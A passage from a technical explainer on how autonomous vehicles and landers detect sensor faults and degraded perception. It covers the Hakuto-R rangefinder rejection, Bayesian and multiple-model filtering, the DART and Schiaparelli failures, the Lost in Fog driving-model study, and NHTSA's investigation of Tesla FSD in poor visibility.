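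3. **The software rejected the rangefinder.** The gap between the measured and estimated altitudes was larger than the designers had expected. The software treated it as a sensor fault and blocked the rangefinder's data from then on.
4. **The lander stopped too high.** At the scheduled landing time, about 01:43, it was upright and descending at less than 1 m/s, as planned. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was really about 5 km up.
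5. **The fuel ran out.** The lander kept descending slowly under power until its tanks were empty, then fell and hit the surface at more than 100 m/s.

At 1 m/s, the remaining 5 km would have taken 83 minutes. The jump at the rim explains only about 3 km of the final error, and ispace's announcement gives no cause for the rest. Drift may have contributed, because the rangefinder no longer corrected the inertial estimate.

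ispace had added the filter deliberately, to keep the lander stable if the rangefinder's hardware failed and gave a false altitude. That was a sensible concern. The weakness was that one large disagreement was enough to exclude the rangefinder for the rest of the flight, and the software had no way to reverse the decision.

ispace had planned to land in Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. It changed the site after completing the critical design review in February 2021, to increase the benefit to itself and its payload customers. Mehta's *Moon Monday #129* puts the choice of the Atlas site just a month before the launch in December 2022, while Space.com's *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater* puts the change several months before it. ispace had tested landings on the plain extensively, but its simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the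 new route. The American company Draper had developed the software, but ispace accepted the blame because it had set the requirements.

### Weighing the explanations with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines the designers' prior expectations with the sensor's readings. The odds that terrain rather than a fault caused the jump equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a jump over that terrain divided by its probability with a faulty sensor. In this illustration, the jump is equally likely under either explanation, so the ratio is 1 and the odds are the same after the jump as before it.

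| Prior probability of such terrain | Prior probability of a sensor fault | Odds after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 route in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 to 1 for terrain |
| 1 route in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 to 1 for a fault |

The sensor reading is the same in both rows. For a landing on a plain, designers might justify a figure close to the second row. For a route known to cross a 3 km rim, the jump is almost certain, and the odds that terrain caused it rise to about 10,000 to 1. The diagnosis should therefore change with the landing site, even if the lander's hardware and software stay the same.

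A rule that permanently rejects a sensor after one large jump in effect assigns a prior probability of zero to the possibility that terrain caused the jump. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so later readings can't correct the diagnosis. Even a prior of one in a million is hard to defend, since no designer has data on a million routes. Unknown uncertainty, the possibility of conditions that the designers did not model, is a good reason to use a higher prior.

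The prior probability of a sensor fault should also be based on evidence. ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed on 6 June 2025, and this time the rangefinder was at fault. ispace (2025) found that valid measurements had arrived too late for the lander to slow down, probably because the instrument had deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that contact ended at a height of 193 m, while the lander was descending at 42 m/s. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that the software changes made after the first crash had worked.

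One rangefinder problem in two landings is too little data to estimate a rate, but it makes 1 in 10,000 look optimistic for a new lander. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the odds in the first row would be even.

Priors can also go out of date. The open-source drone autopilot INAV used to ignore GPS positions that were too far from its projected position. Its developers designed this rule around the drones and receivers of about 2016. With newer equipment, the rule rejected many good positions, and they removed it in version 5.0, according to INAV's *GPS Failsafe and Glitch Protection*.

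### Waiting for later readings

Later readings can often distinguish a sensor fault from a real change, because a real change persists after a spike would have disappeared. Suppose each reading after the jump is ten times as likely over real terrain as with a faulty sensor, since few faults produce readings that fall smoothly as the lander descends. If the odds start at 100 to 1 for a fault, they are even after two such readings and 100 to 1 for terrain after four.

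The factor of ten depends on the kind of fault. A rangefinder with a constant bias of 3 km would also give smoothly falling readings, so for that fault the factor is 1 and waiting does not help.

Ruckdeschel proposes running both of his modified filters at once. The software normally uses the filter that resists bad readings. If that filter produces five large residuals in a row, the software replaces its last five estimates with those of the filter that follows changes, and continues from there. At ten readings a second, this causes a half-second delay. The method would accept a crater floor as a real change, but it would also accept a steady bias in the sensor. Ruckdeschel warns that the method has trouble when bad readings and real changes occur close together.

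Ruckdeschel, Spangl and Pupashenko (2012), in *Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers*, apply similar filters to satellite positioning in cars. They show that when the sensors do not measure every part of the state, no method can follow certain real changes until more readings arrive.

A machine can also act to get more informative readings. *Optimal Active Fault Detection in Inverter-Based Grids* (2022) describes software for electricity networks that runs one Kalman filter for a healthy system and one for a faulty system. It starts by giving each case a probability of 50% and updates both probabilities over eight time steps. Deliberately adding a small disturbance makes the two cases easier to tell apart.

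A lander could do something similar by tilting. If it is really 5,000 m above flat ground, a tilt of 10 degrees lengthens the laser's path by about 77 m. If it is at 2,000 m and the rangefinder has a bias of 3,000 m, the same tilt lengthens the path by only about 31 m. Tilting can reveal a constant bias, which waiting can't, but it uses time and fuel, and uneven ground could easily hide the 46 m difference between the two cases.

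### Keeping several explanations alive

Multiple-model filters do not commit to one explanation straight away. They run several Kalman filters in parallel, each based on a different assumption, such as "the rangefinder works" or "the rangefinder has a bias". *MAPS* (2025), which applies the method to control systems whose properties change, describes the steps of a common version, the interacting multiple model filter:

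1. Mix the filters' previous estimates, allowing for the chance that the situation has switched from one model to another.
2. Let each filter make its own prediction and update it with the new reading.
3. Use each filter's residual and variance to calculate how likely the reading was under its model.
4. Update the probability of each model by Bayes' rule.

The designers set the switching probabilities used in step 1 in advance. *State Estimation* (2026) gives the example of a tracked object that changes from one pattern of motion to another. If designers leave some chance of switching to every model, no model's probability stays at zero, and a model that fitted badly a minute ago can become the most probable again.

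*Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Identification Using Multiple Model-based Hybrid Kalman Filter* (2015) tests the approach on a gas turbine by adding a 3% bias to each of five sensors. The filter that assumes the right fault has the smallest residuals, so its probability rises. The amount of computation grows with the number of explanations. Five sensors need six filters, one for the healthy engine and one for each fault, and covering every pair of simultaneous faults takes ten more.

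The filter's probabilities always add up to 100% across the listed models, so if the true explanation is missing, the filter shifts probability to the model that fits least badly. Suppose a lander's filter has models for a healthy rangefinder over a plain and a biased rangefinder, but none for a crater. As the lander crossed a crater's rim, the filter could assign almost all the probability to a fault. Designers should therefore also check whether even the best-fitting model has unusually large residuals.

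Combining the explanations into a single estimate can also be misleading. If the lander is equally likely to be at 2,000 m or 5,000 m, the average is 3,500 m, which is wrong under both explanations. Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead (2020), in *Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter*, criticise earlier filters for representing the two possibilities with a single-peaked distribution.

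An alternative is a particle filter, in which each particle represents one possible history of bad readings and real changes. If each reading can be normal, bad or the result of a real change, ten readings have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories, so the software keeps a fixed number and discards the rest. It can also revise an earlier diagnosis, which helps with changes that take many readings to detect, such as a slightly different rate of descent.

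Fisch and colleagues report accurate results with only a few particles. They demonstrated the filter on data from computer servers and on machine temperatures, so its performance on a vehicle is still untested. The software may also discard the correct history before the evidence for it arrives.

### Consulting a map or another sensor

A terrain map lets software predict both a jump in the sensor's readings and its timing, which helps distinguish terrain from a fault. Suppose a descent lasts an hour, and the map puts the rim crossing within a particular ten seconds. If a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of beginning during that hour, and is equally likely to begin at any moment, the chance that it begins in those ten seconds is about 1 in 3.6 million. A jump at the predicted time is therefore far more likely to be the rim than a fault.

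This works only if the map is accurate and the lander knows where it is. At a ground speed of 100 m/s, a position error of 1 km shifts the crossing by ten seconds, so the software has to accept a wider time window, which weakens the evidence.

A second sensor that measures height above the ground, such as a radar altimeter, can settle the question without a map, but it adds mass, power use and expense. The sensor's own condition is also useful evidence. A rangefinder that receives a strong, clean echo is less likely to be faulty than one that receives a weak echo. In their templates for safety arguments, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) similarly give a safety monitor an "environmental guard" and a separate "health guard".

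Astronauts made much of this judgement on the Apollo lunar lander. Its computer displayed DELTAH, the difference between the landing radar's altitude reading and the computer's own estimate, according to Eyles, who programmed the landing software. According to NASA, the crew then entered a command, Verb 57, to make the computer use the radar data. They could consider the terrain and the state of the radar before deciding. An autonomous lander needs software that makes the same comparison.

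### Letting a rejected sensor back in

If software has no rule for readmitting a sensor, it can lock out a healthy one permanently. A user of the drone autopilot PX4 raised this problem in a forum discussion, *EKF2 Innovation Rejection*. If the autopilot rejects GPS for ten seconds, its position estimate drifts, and a correct GPS reading may then look wrong because it is too far from the estimate. According to the reply, PX4 increases the stated uncertainty of its position and velocity until it can accept GPS readings again. It leaves its estimates of tilt and sensor bias alone, because a sudden change in those could be dangerous.

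Another autopilot, ArduPilot, uses a time limit. It ignores a GPS position that is too far from the one predicted from the inertial unit, but if the disagreement lasts, usually for about seven seconds, it resets its estimate to the GPS position. Users can also adjust how much position uncertainty to allow before the reset. As ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* explains, a higher limit lets the drone ignore larger GPS errors, but it also lets errors from the inertial unit and compass build up for longer. With a seven-second limit, Hakuto-R would have started using its rangefinder again soon after it passed the rim.

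Such rules assume that a persistent disagreement means the estimate is wrong, which is not always true. In the forum report *EKF2 Height Reset Snapping to Baro raw height, 40m alt difference*, a PX4 user describes a drone whose estimated height was about 28 m. A pressure disturbance raised its barometer's reading to about 35 m, and the software reset the estimate to that value, although GPS gave a steady 26 m.

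NASA's DART spacecraft repeated a similar mistake for hours. In April 2005 it was supposed to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM without human help. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, its estimated and measured positions differed so much that the software discarded the estimate and restarted from the main GPS receiver. That receiver's velocity measurements were off by a constant amount, about 0.6 m/s, which was enough to produce an error of about 108 m in three minutes. The estimate kept diverging, and the software kept resetting it, about once every three minutes throughout the mission.

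The false data made DART fire its thrusters too often and use up its propellant. Less than 11 hours into the mission, it hit MUBLCOM at 1.5 m/s. DART's navigation software placed the satellite 130 m away and calculated that DART was retreating at 0.3 m/s. The collision-avoidance system couldn't prevent the impact because it used the same navigation data.

The accident happened only because several errors combined. The team knew about the receiver's bias but had never installed the software correction, and it had assumed a perfect velocity measurement in its simulations. A late change to the filter had also given too much weight to the estimate. Tests after the accident showed that the cycle of resets would have ended with the original setting. A simple counter could also have shown that resetting to this receiver was not solving the problem.

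Software has less drastic options than excluding a sensor completely or resetting to it. It can reduce the weight of whichever source is less reliable at the time, as Gammelli and colleagues describe for a wheeled robot that combines satellite positions with wheel rotations. It can also keep recording a rejected sensor's readings and readmit the sensor gradually once they return to normal.

A better test of whether a sensor is working normally is whether its readings change at the rate the inertial unit measures, not simply whether they agree with the estimate. Hakuto-R's rangefinder would never have qualified by agreeing with the estimate, but it would probably have passed the rate test over level ground after the rim. A sensor with a constant bias would also pass, so the rate test still needs support from a map or another sensor.

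Readmitting a healthy sensor can also end in a crash if another part of the estimate is wrong. When Europe's Schiaparelli lander opened its parachute during its descent to Mars on 19 October 2016, it swung faster than its inertial unit could measure, according to *ExoMars 2016*, the European Space Agency's inquiry report (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017). The software calculated the lander's orientation as if it kept rotating at the maximum measurable rate, and the estimate ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

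The radar later gave consistent distances to the ground. To convert a distance into an altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's estimated tilt. With a tilt of 165 degrees, for example, a distance of 4 km becomes an altitude of −3.9 km. After the radar and the estimate had disagreed for more than five seconds, the software used the radar anyway, because the designers had reasoned that landing without it was impossible. The software did not check whether the estimated orientation was wrong or whether a negative altitude made sense.

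The lander released its parachute and fired its thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. It then fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 150 m/s. The radar showed no sign of a fault, so the impossible altitude calculated from its readings should have raised doubts about the lander's estimate of its orientation.

### One odd sensor or several

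Comparing all the sensors with the prediction can help locate the error. If only one deviates, that sensor has probably failed. If many deviate at once, the prediction is more likely to be wrong, because independent sensors rarely fail together.

Suppose three sensors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight, and the model used to predict their readings has a 1 in a million chance of being badly wrong. If the sensors fail independently, all three will fail on 1 flight in a trillion. If all three deviate from the prediction, and either explanation would produce the same readings, a wrong model is a million times more likely than three failed sensors.

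Common-cause failures can remove that advantage. If they make up 1% of each sensor's failures, all three sensors fail together on 1 flight in a million, and the odds become even. For example, when airspeed probes ice up together, their readings can look like a real loss of speed.

On aircraft that can both hover and fly on wings, the ArduPilot software scores how far the compass, position and velocity data disagree with its estimate during hover. If any two scores stay above a threshold for one second, the software stops relying on the position estimate and either lands or gives the pilot more control. According to ArduPilot, a low threshold can trigger this response during aggressive manoeuvres, while a high one lets a drone with a bad estimate fly further off course. Position and velocity can both come from the same GPS receiver, so two bad scores may reflect a single fault.

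The test can also fail when only one sensor is able to detect a change. At the crater rim, Hakuto-R's rangefinder disagreed with the prediction and the inertial unit agreed with it. But the inertial unit could not have detected the drop in the ground, so its agreement was no evidence against the rangefinder. When engineers count the sensors that support a prediction, they should leave out any that would have given the same reading whether or not the prediction was right.

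## Detecting that cameras, lidar or radar can no longer see

A residual test needs a reading to compare with its prediction. When a camera system misses a pedestrian, it usually produces no reading, and its output looks the same as on an empty road. Engineers therefore need other ways to detect that a camera, lidar or radar has lost part of its view. Some examine the raw signal, and others the software that interprets it.

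### Why a missed object leaves no trace

A perception model is software that finds objects in sensor data. It is now usually a neural network trained on many labelled examples. A typical camera model works in four steps.

1. It selects many regions of the image that might contain an object.
2. It calculates a raw score for each possible label, including "background".
3. It converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 100%.
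4. It discards every region in which no object's probability reaches a threshold, such as 50%, and sends the rest to the planner.

Suppose fog has reduced a pedestrian to a pale smudge, and the raw scores are 1 for a car, 2 for a pedestrian and 5 for background. Step 3 raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives background a probability of 148/159, or about 94%. That figure only compares the three labels with each other, and does not measure whether the training data contained anything like this image. Step 4 then discards the region, so the planner receives a list with no pedestrian and no indication of uncertainty.

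A lower threshold helps only in milder cases. If the pedestrian's probability were 35%, a threshold of 30% would keep the region, but it would also keep more shadows and road signs that the car might brake for. In the example above, the probability is about 5%, and a threshold that low would produce a very large number of false pedestrian detections.

If a pedestrian was detected a second ago but is not detected now, tracking software can also predict where they should be and flag the missing detection as suspicious. This does not help with a pedestrian whom the model never detected.

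### Checking the raw signal

A camera check can run on every image before the perception model does.

1. Count the pixels that are completely white or black, which are signs of glare or underexposure.
2. Measure contrast and sharpness from the differences between neighbouring pixels.
3. Divide the image into tiles and compare each tile with earlier images. Dirt on the lens stays in the same place while the scene moves.
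4. Report any tile that fails for longer than a set time.

The tiles matter because a small blockage can hide a person. In an illustrative image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a 1.7 m pedestrian 60 m away is about 28 pixels tall. A mud spot 40 pixels across can cover the pedestrian completely but takes up less than 0.1% of the image. An alarm set to trigger when 5% of the image is blocked would stay off.

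Fog is hard to measure from the average sharpness of the whole image. At a visibility of 100 m, an object 10 m away keeps about 74% of its contrast, while an object 50 m away keeps only 22%. The nearby road fills much of the picture, so the average can look acceptable when the distant part, where the car most needs warning, has faded. Checking average sharpness also produces false alarms in scenes that are naturally smooth or dark, such as a snowfield or an unlit road.

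A more direct test uses objects whose positions are on a map. If the software normally recognises a particular road sign at 120 m and today recognises it only at 45 m, the camera has lost most of its range, whatever the cause. But the test works only where there are signs, and a sign is easier to see than a person in dark clothing.

A similar test with lidar can estimate visibility in fog, which the illustrative shuttle bus needed to measure. Suppose a mapped wall 40 m away returns only 20% of its usual signal. If fog is the cause, the formula for the shuttle's lidar range gives a visibility of about 150 m, the limit of its operational design domain.

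A dirty lidar window could also cut the echo to 20% of its usual strength, so the software needs a second target at a different distance to tell dirt from fog. Dirt weakens every echo by the same factor, while fog weakens distant echoes more. If a wall at 20 m returns 45% of its usual signal, fog explains both results, but if it returns 20%, the window is probably dirty.

The software can count lidar echoes where there are no mapped walls. Beams that point down at the road should nearly always return an echo, so a sector with no road echoes suggests a blockage. Wet asphalt causes false alarms because it reflects much of the laser light away like a mirror. Beams that point at the sky can't be used to check the sensor's window, because they return no echo even when it is clean. Dense fog often adds a cloud of weak echoes within a few metres of the sensor.

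A radar blocked by wet snow detects fewer parked cars, posts and guardrails than usual. Detections also drop on an empty desert road, so a check that looks for this drop either raises false alarms there or has to wait until the vehicle passes something that should reflect radar.

All of these checks can show that a signal is poor, but the perception model can still misinterpret a good one. For example, a sharp, well-exposed image of an overturned white lorry passes every check, and the model may still label the lorry as sky.

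### Checking the perception model

One way to check the model itself is to train several copies from different random starting points and compare their answers. Suppose five copies estimate the probability that a faint shape is a pedestrian at 70%, 10%, 50%, 5% and 60%. The average of 39% is below the threshold, but the wide spread shows that the answer depends on the random starting point, so the planner should treat the shape as a possible pedestrian.

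If fog completely hides the pedestrian, all five copies may agree on 2%. They learned from the same data and receive the same image, so their errors are far from independent, like those of the 27 programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Running five copies also takes about five times as much computation as running one.

Uncertainty can also be estimated with a single network, which takes less computation. In *Information-Theoretic Odometry Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and Tao (2022) built a network that estimates a machine's motion and represents its input internally as a probability distribution instead of fixed numbers. A wide distribution is a sign of poor data, and discarding the most uncertain results made the motion estimates more accurate. However, a single network can still report low uncertainty when its estimate is wrong.

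Another approach measures how far an input is from the data on which a learned model was trained. Sensor data unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution.

1. Run the model on its training images and record some of the numbers it calculates internally, called features.
2. Calculate the average and spread of each feature, and how the features vary together.
3. For a new image, measure how far its features lie from the averages, in standard deviations.
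4. Flag the image if the distance is greater than for, say, 99% of normal images.

The calculation is the same as in the residual test. If a detector uses two independent features, and a new image is 3 standard deviations from the average on one and 2 on the other, its score is 3² + 2² = 13. If both features follow a bell curve, only 1% of normal images score above 9.21, so the detector flags this one.

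The weakness of this method is that it flags unfamiliar inputs, whether or not they are dangerous. A bus in a new colour may be far from the training data and still easy to recognise. It is worse when a dangerous input is familiar. If developers add thousands of foggy images to the training data, the detector stops flagging fog because it is now familiar, but the vehicle still can't see a pedestrian beyond the range of visibility.

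Developers can avoid that problem by training a second model, the monitor, to predict the perception model's errors instead of detecting unusual images as the distance check does. They run the perception model on recorded drives for which they know the objects' positions, mark each image in which it missed something important, and train the monitor to recognise such images. They then test the monitor on drives it has not seen.

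Dangerous misses are rare, which makes the alarms hard to trust. Suppose 1% of images contain a dangerous miss, and the monitor catches 80% of those with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 10,000 images, it flags 80 of the 100 bad ones and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so about one alarm in seven is correct. That may be enough to justify slowing down slightly, but not emergency braking.

The recordings are also hard to label correctly. If people label them from the camera images, they miss the same pedestrians that fog hid from the model, and the monitor learns that those images were fine. The labels need to come from a source that worked at the time, such as a radar, a second vehicle or a staged test with a dummy at a known place. Developers also have to retrain the monitor when they update the perception model, since the new version makes different errors. Conformal prediction, which sets error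 bounds from past errors, also depends on representative data.

### What corrupted-sensor benchmarks measure

Researchers measure how much degraded sensor data reduces a model's performance by adding artificial fog, snow, blur or noise to labelled recordings and running the same model again. Michaelis and colleagues did this in 2019 with 15 kinds of image damage, and standard object detectors kept only about 30% to 60% of their normal performance. In 2023, Dong and colleagues applied 27 kinds of damage to camera and lidar data and tested 24 models that locate objects in three dimensions. Models that used cameras alone were extremely vulnerable to damaged images, while models that combined cameras with lidar were less affected.

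Newer benchmarks test vision-language-action models, which take in images and produce text and movements. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) summarises several of them. RoboDriveVLM, from 2025, applied six sensor and five text-prompt corruptions to driving models, and found the models fragile to attacks through the prompt. Eva-VLA varied physical details such as lighting angle and table height for robots that handle objects, and reported failure rates above 60%.

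Most benchmarks measure how well the model detects objects or completes its task, but not whether the system detects that its sensors have degraded, which can matter more for safety. For example, a car that loses half its sensing range and slows down is safer than one that loses a quarter and keeps its speed.

### The "Lost in Fog" experiment

Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who work at Nvidia, looked for such a sign in the explanations that a driving model writes. They tested Nvidia's Alpamayo R1, which has 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short reason for its decision, and predicts the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points.

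The experiment used 1,996 recorded driving scenes. For each scene, the model ran once on the original images and once on each of eight altered versions, for a total of about 18,000 runs. Every run used the same random seed, so that chance in the model's word choice would not differ between runs. The table gives the average distance between the predicted path and the path the car took, and compares each altered run with the model's output for the original images.

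| Change to the images | Average path error | Explanation changed | Path deviated by over 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | | |
| Light fog (visibility about 500 m) | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Heavy fog (about 100 m) | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Brightness raised to 1.6 times normal | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Brightness cut to 0.4 times normal | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Noise, level 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
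| Noise, level 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Noise, level 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise, level 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

Under the heaviest noise, the average error rose by only 15%, from 2.00 to 2.30 m, but 70.6% of the paths deviated by more than 5 m. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe 5 m as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed, which probably overstates the danger. Their formula defines the deviation as the square root of the sum of the squared gaps at all 64 points, so if every point moved by just 0.625 m, the deviation would be √64 × 0.625 = 5 m.

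Their other figures support this reading. The average deviation over all the altered images was about 10 m, but the original and altered paths were each only about 2 m from the real one on average, so they can't have been 10 m apart at a typical point. The mildest noise pushed 18.8% of the paths past the 5 m mark but raised the average error by only 1 cm, so many of the changed paths were probably about as good as the originals. Heavy noise still makes the model's plans much less stable, since it raised the share of paths past the 5 m mark to 70.6%.

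The explanations are the more worrying result. In one example, the model first planned to keep its distance from the vehicle directly ahead. With heavy noise, it missed the vehicle and planned to stay in its lane, explaining that nothing needed its attention. This explanation was as fluent and confident as the first. Across the experiment, the model's statements that the road ahead was clear were worded just as confidently when the images were damaged as when they were clean.

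A single explanation is therefore a poor warning, but a change in the explanation is somewhat informative. The deviation averaged 21.8 m when the explanation changed and 4.1 m when it stayed the same. Used as an alarm for deviations above 5 m, a changed explanation caught 65% of them and gave a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. The alarm was weakest under the heaviest noise, where the images were worst (63% caught, 27% false alarms), and did better in light fog (77% and 4%).

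The alarm can't yet work on a road, because it compares the explanation for an image with the explanation for an undamaged copy of that image. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next, or training a small monitor to predict large deviations, but they have tested neither. The model also took 8 to 15 seconds per scene on a data-centre chip. At 15 m/s, a car would travel 120 to 225 m in that time.

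Cleaning up the images hardly helped. The best of six standard filters reduced the deviation by 0.7 m on average, which was not statistically significant. The filters seemed to reduce large deviations and increase small ones, but this may partly be regression to the mean, since extreme results tend to be less extreme on any second run.

The fog, noise and lighting were synthetic, and the car's predicted path never affected the next image. In real driving, a small error can change the next image and lead to larger errors. Real fog also lasts from one image to the next, which gives a monitor more time to detect it.

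### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

A US investigation centres on the same question of whether a system can detect its own loss of sight. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, opened a case on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires constant human supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian.

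FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it introduced software that was supposed to detect when the cameras' view was degraded. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to the regulator on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day.

In March 2026, the regulator moved the case to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall, according to the journalists Sriram and Shepardson. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, including one that was fatal and another that caused an injury. It also lists six more recent incidents for investigators to examine.

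The problem was described in 2024 as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, and by 2026, more narrowly, as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, as Alpamayo R1 did in the noisy images.

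Tesla's own analysis found that the updated software might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA also notes that Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that a new "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Even if that is right, counting light more precisely can't recover light that fog or dust has scattered away.

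The documents are better evidence of how the detection failed than of how often it fails. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a crash rate, because there is no figure for how far the cars drove on FSD in poor visibility. There is also no figure for how often human drivers crash in the same conditions. The count of nine could be too low, because Tesla said gaps in its data prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the regulator believes this may have led to under-reporting.

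The case was still open in July 2026, when the regulator sent Tesla 24 requests with a deadline of 12 August. The regulator can close the case or demand a recall.

### What a manufacturer should measure

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the July letter, is also useful as a test plan for other camera systems. It asks how long each of these steps takes in every type of reduced visibility:

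- from the moment something first obscures the view until the system recognises the problem;
- from recognition until the system decides to stay on or disengage;
- from recognition until it alerts the driver;
- from the alert until it disengages.

Each interval needs its own figure. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) might enter a dust cloud that hides a stopped lorry.

| Stage | Time | Distance |
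|---|---|---|
| Software recognises the poor view | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| Software alerts the driver | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Driver reacts | 1.5 s | 45 m |
| Driver brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² | 5.0 s | 75 m |
| Total | 8.0 s | 165 m |

If the lorry is 150 m away when the car enters the dust, the car hits it, even though the software detected the problem within a second. If the system also disengages one second after the alert, nobody controls the car for the last half-second of the driver's reaction time. Averaging these times would hide the worst cases, so a manufacturer should report how often each interval exceeds the time available.

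The letter asks for detection distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with a measure of severity such as the visibility range. It distinguishes the distance at which the system detects an object from the distance at which it can classify it. A system might detect something at 80 m but recognise it as a vehicle only at 40 m, and if the planner waits for the label, the shorter distance limits the safe speed. The letter also asks how accurately the system measures relative speed in each condition, which a car needs to determine whether the vehicle ahead has stopped.

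Tesla must also provide the number of correct alarms, false alarms, correct silences and misses, and the threshold it used. All four counts are necessary because a manufacturer can improve any one of them by moving the threshold. Tesla must also state how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust, what it changed to reduce false braking, and whether those changes caused more misses.

The driver also has to notice the alert. According to NHTSA, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. In its letter, the agency asks what studies supported this. There may be a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often, but a driver who is watching the road can easily miss a silent yellow message.

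The hardest question to answer is which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all, because a manufacturer can list only the ones it has found. To find more, engineers need a reference independent of the car's cameras, such as a roadside visibility meter or a test vehicle with lidar and radar.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla's choice of cameras is part of a wider dispute. The case for using only cameras is that a second sensor can add ambiguity. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, made this argument in messages to the site's editor, writing that "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise." Electrek is a news site strongly critical of Tesla's approach.

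A radar with an angular resolution of 4 degrees can't separate objects less than about 7 m apart at a distance of 100 m, so it may be unable to tell a stopped car from a bridge above the road. Suppose the radar reports both, and a car passes under 1,000 bridges for every stopped vehicle in its lane. Software that brakes for every report would be wrong 1,000 times out of 1,001. In clear weather, camera images can show which reports are stopped vehicles, but then the radar adds little. The camera can't do this in fog, so even there a low-resolution radar helps less than its range suggests.

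Cameras can be enough when they have a clear view. In 2022, the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP gave the camera-only Tesla Model Y 98% for its safety-assistance systems, one of the highest scores it had awarded. Its rules require dry weather and visibility of more than 1 km for such tests, so the score does not show how cameras perform without a clear view, as in the nine crashes.

A better radar weakens the argument. With a resolution of 1 degree, the uncertain width at 100 m shrinks from 7 m to under 2 m, and a radar that also measures height can separate a bridge from a car. Musk conceded in the same messages that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but wrote that no such radar existed. Electrek says high-resolution radars are now widely available.

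In theory, an extra sensor can't make the best possible estimate worse, because the software can always ignore it. In practice, it makes an estimate worse when the software gives it too much weight, as the Kalman filter did with the biased altimeter. Zhang and colleagues derive conditions under which an additional sensor is guaranteed to improve a motion estimate. Essentially, the sensor has to contribute information that the others lack, which radar does much more easily in fog than on a clear day. Musk's claim is therefore mostly about how well the software combines sensors, and it could be true of Tesla's radar and software in 2021 without being true in general.

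The benchmark by Dong and colleagues is the most direct evidence for mixed sensors, since it applied the same kinds of damage to both designs. The Tesla crashes also support mixed sensors, but less strongly. They happened in glare, fog and dust, which radar mostly passes through, but no comparable group of cars with radar drove the same roads, so nobody can say how many of the nine crashes radar would have prevented.

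In its July letter, the regulator demands the records behind an internal Tesla file titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. Electrek thinks the file almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detected what cameras missed, but that is a guess from the title, and the contents are not public.

Camera advocates' main objection to radar is that it causes false braking, so it matters how dangerous that braking is. In July 2026, the regulator closed a four-year-old investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little evidence of danger (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). This weakens the case for accepting more missed obstacles in exchange for fewer false alarms, but the finding covers only how those cars braked, and a full stop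 on a motorway would be more dangerous.

The evidence favours mixed sensors for any vehicle that has to keep driving in fog, dust or low sun. A camera-only car can still be safe if it reliably detects that its view is failing and slows down in time, but its safety then depends completely on the degradation detector. In the crashes under investigation, that detector reacted late or not at all.

### Ingenuity's last flight

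A camera can also fail to provide useful data when its view is clear. NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity, which had survived the wrong timestamps on its sixth flight, made its 72nd and last flight on 18 January 2024, planned as a simple vertical hop. It climbed to 12 m, hovered for 4.5 seconds and started down at 1 m/s. Contact ended when the helicopter was about 1 m above the ground.

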